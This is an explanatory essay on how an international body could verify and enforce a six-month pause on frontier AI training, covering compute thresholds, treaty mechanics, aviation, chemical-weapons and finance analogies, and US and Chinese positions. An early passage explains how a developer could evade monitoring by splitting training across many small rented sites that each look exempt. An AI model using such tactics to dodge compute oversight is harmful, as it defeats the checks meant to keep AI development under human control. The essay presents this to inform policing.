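In late 2024 Prime Intellect, an American start-up, trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 H100 chips across three continents. The run took about 6 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of 10^26 but above the level at which MIRI would require monitoring.

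Under MIRI's limit on chips, the risk of evasion depends on the training threshold. Reaching 10^24 operations in six months takes 160 H100s. A developer could put 16 in each of ten rented offices, and every office would appear exempt. Reaching 10^26 in the same time would take a thousand such offices, even if slow internet connections between them didn't delay training. A high threshold is therefore much easier to police than a low one. But as algorithms improve, the agency has to lower the threshold, which makes hidden sites a more effective way to cheat.

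### Aviation, chemicals and finance

Regroup Playbook argues that policymakers should look to aviation instead of nuclear weapons, since AI, like flying, is already part of everyday life. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards for its 193 member states and audits their regulators, but it cannot ground an aircraft. Regulators grounded Boeing's 737 MAX country by country in March 2019, starting with China, and the United States followed two days later.

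That was a coordinated stop with no central order, and it worked because an airliner is of little use if other countries ban it from their airspace. The same pressure could work against a dangerous AI model on sale worldwide, but it would have little effect on one still in training.

Chemical weapons may be the best comparison for inspection because many of their ingredients, like chips, have ordinary industrial uses. *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (Robinson and Üzümcü, 2026) appeals to the world's record of governing such dangers. Ahmet Üzümcü used to run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, whose members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member council vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover equipment or limit access to protect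 trade secrets, but it must then make every reasonable effort to address the concern another way.

That procedure would be close to ideal, at least on paper, for checking the rumour in the third month of the halt, but no government has ever used it. Members seem to fear a failed accusation or a retaliatory inspection of their own sites. The United States and China would probably have the same fears about inspections of their data centres.

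Trager prefers the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, as a model. The G7 set it up in 1989 with a paragraph in a summit declaration. It has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards. It judges whether countries regulate their banks properly, without inspecting the banks itself, and lists the countries that do not. Banks then avoid those countries for fear of fines, so being listed hurts a country even though the task force cannot punish anyone.

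This would be a good way to spread rules on testing and incident reports, but it is too slow for a pause. A full evaluation of one country can take 18 months, three times as long as the pause itself. A country could also have excellent laws while one of its companies secretly trained a model.

### How an international decision would reach a company

International law mostly binds states, so an agency's decision would stop a training run only if some national authority could enforce it. Suppose that the United States and China turn the six-month halt into a treaty and create an agency to verify it. The order would reach the five developers like this:

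1. The two governments agree on the compute limit, the inspection rules and the conditions for resuming.
2. The US Senate approves the treaty by two-thirds, or both chambers approve it as an ordinary law. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ratifies it.
3. Congress makes it illegal to exceed the limit and names an agency to enforce the ban. Chinese regulators issue matching orders.
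4. The national authorities collect declarations from the companies and pass them to the international agency.
5. Inspectors visit. If a US company refuses to let them in, officials ask a judge for a warrant, as the law implementing the chemical weapons treaty already provides.

The third step is essential in the United States. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a judgment of the International Court of Justice did not bind Texas because Congress had not made it domestic law, and that the president could not do so alone. Without a statute, an agency's order to stop training would probably not bind US companies either. A Security Council resolution would face the same problem, because the 1945 statute that lets the president carry out the Council's sanctions covers dealings with foreign countries and their nationals, not domestic training by a US company.

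Once the statute is in place, the fifth developer must also stop if it is American. The rented data centre is harder to deal with. The US and Chinese governments can order their own companies to open their records, but inspectors can enter the building only if the host country agrees. The treaty would need either that country as a member or a clause forbidding developers to rent computers in any country that does not admit inspectors. Adding the clause would probably be quicker.

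In the fifth month, the Chinese company would submit its safety work to the agency instead of announcing a decision. If the agency said no and the company resumed anyway, China would have to stop it. If China refused, the agency could not force it to comply, but it could report the violation, and the United States could end its own halt or cut off China's supply of chips.

### The American and Chinese positions

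The Trump administration has been hostile to the idea. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Tanner and colleagues report that the administration sent a working-level official to the Geneva Dialogue, where her remarks emphasised adoption and economic growth. The administration prefers groups it leads, such as Pax Silica, a partnership for securing supplies of chips and minerals that had 24 signatories by the end of June 2026. Such a group could one day enforce limits on chips, but the administration created Pax Silica to speed up AI development.

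China presents itself as a supporter of global governance. It voted for the UN Panel and founded WAICO, and a Chinese state institute launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods for evaluating models. China can do all of this and still refuse inspection. WAICO emphasises access to technology, which appeals to developing countries, and its rules would not slow a Chinese developer.

The two governments disagree about whether a world body should exist, and neither has backed one that could enter its data centres. Trager describes their attempts to cooperate on safety as weak and overshadowed by mistrust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. The Cold War partly supports her view, since the superpowers signed arms treaties despite deep distrust. But they could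 count each other's missile silos with satellites, which cannot detect what a chip is computing.

### The case against a central body

Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy considers an AI version of the IAEA unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). This is a strong argument against policing every capable model, but a weaker one against policing the largest training runs, because only a handful of companies can afford them.

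An international AI agency that succeeded in deciding who may train a frontier model would hold enormous power, and whoever controlled it could favour their own developers. The agency would be safer if it could only verify and report, while national governments kept the power to shut down AI systems. However, this would make enforcement less certain.

Inspections can also be used as cover for spying. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi security services. China would remember this if inspectors asked to attach devices to its computers, and American companies would fear for their trade secrets. Recording equipment that both sides can examine would reduce the risk, which is one reason the technical research matters even while there is no prospect of a political agreement.

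A permanent agency might also preserve the lead of the countries that are already ahead in AI. If two countries set a compute limit after their companies had trained the best models, Brazil or India might see it as another Non-Proliferation Treaty, with one rule for the leaders and another for everyone else. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Governments would want something in return for accepting a limit, as countries without nuclear weapons did.

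Finally, the United States may not need an agreement with China to slow down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. When US companies slow down, Chinese developers have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or automated research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

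If that is right, Congress could impose the six-month halt on American developers without waiting for a treaty. But a Chinese company that kept working at full pace would nearly catch up in that time. A halt in one country would also do nothing about the danger of an accident in a Chinese laboratory, which only some form of international inspection could address.
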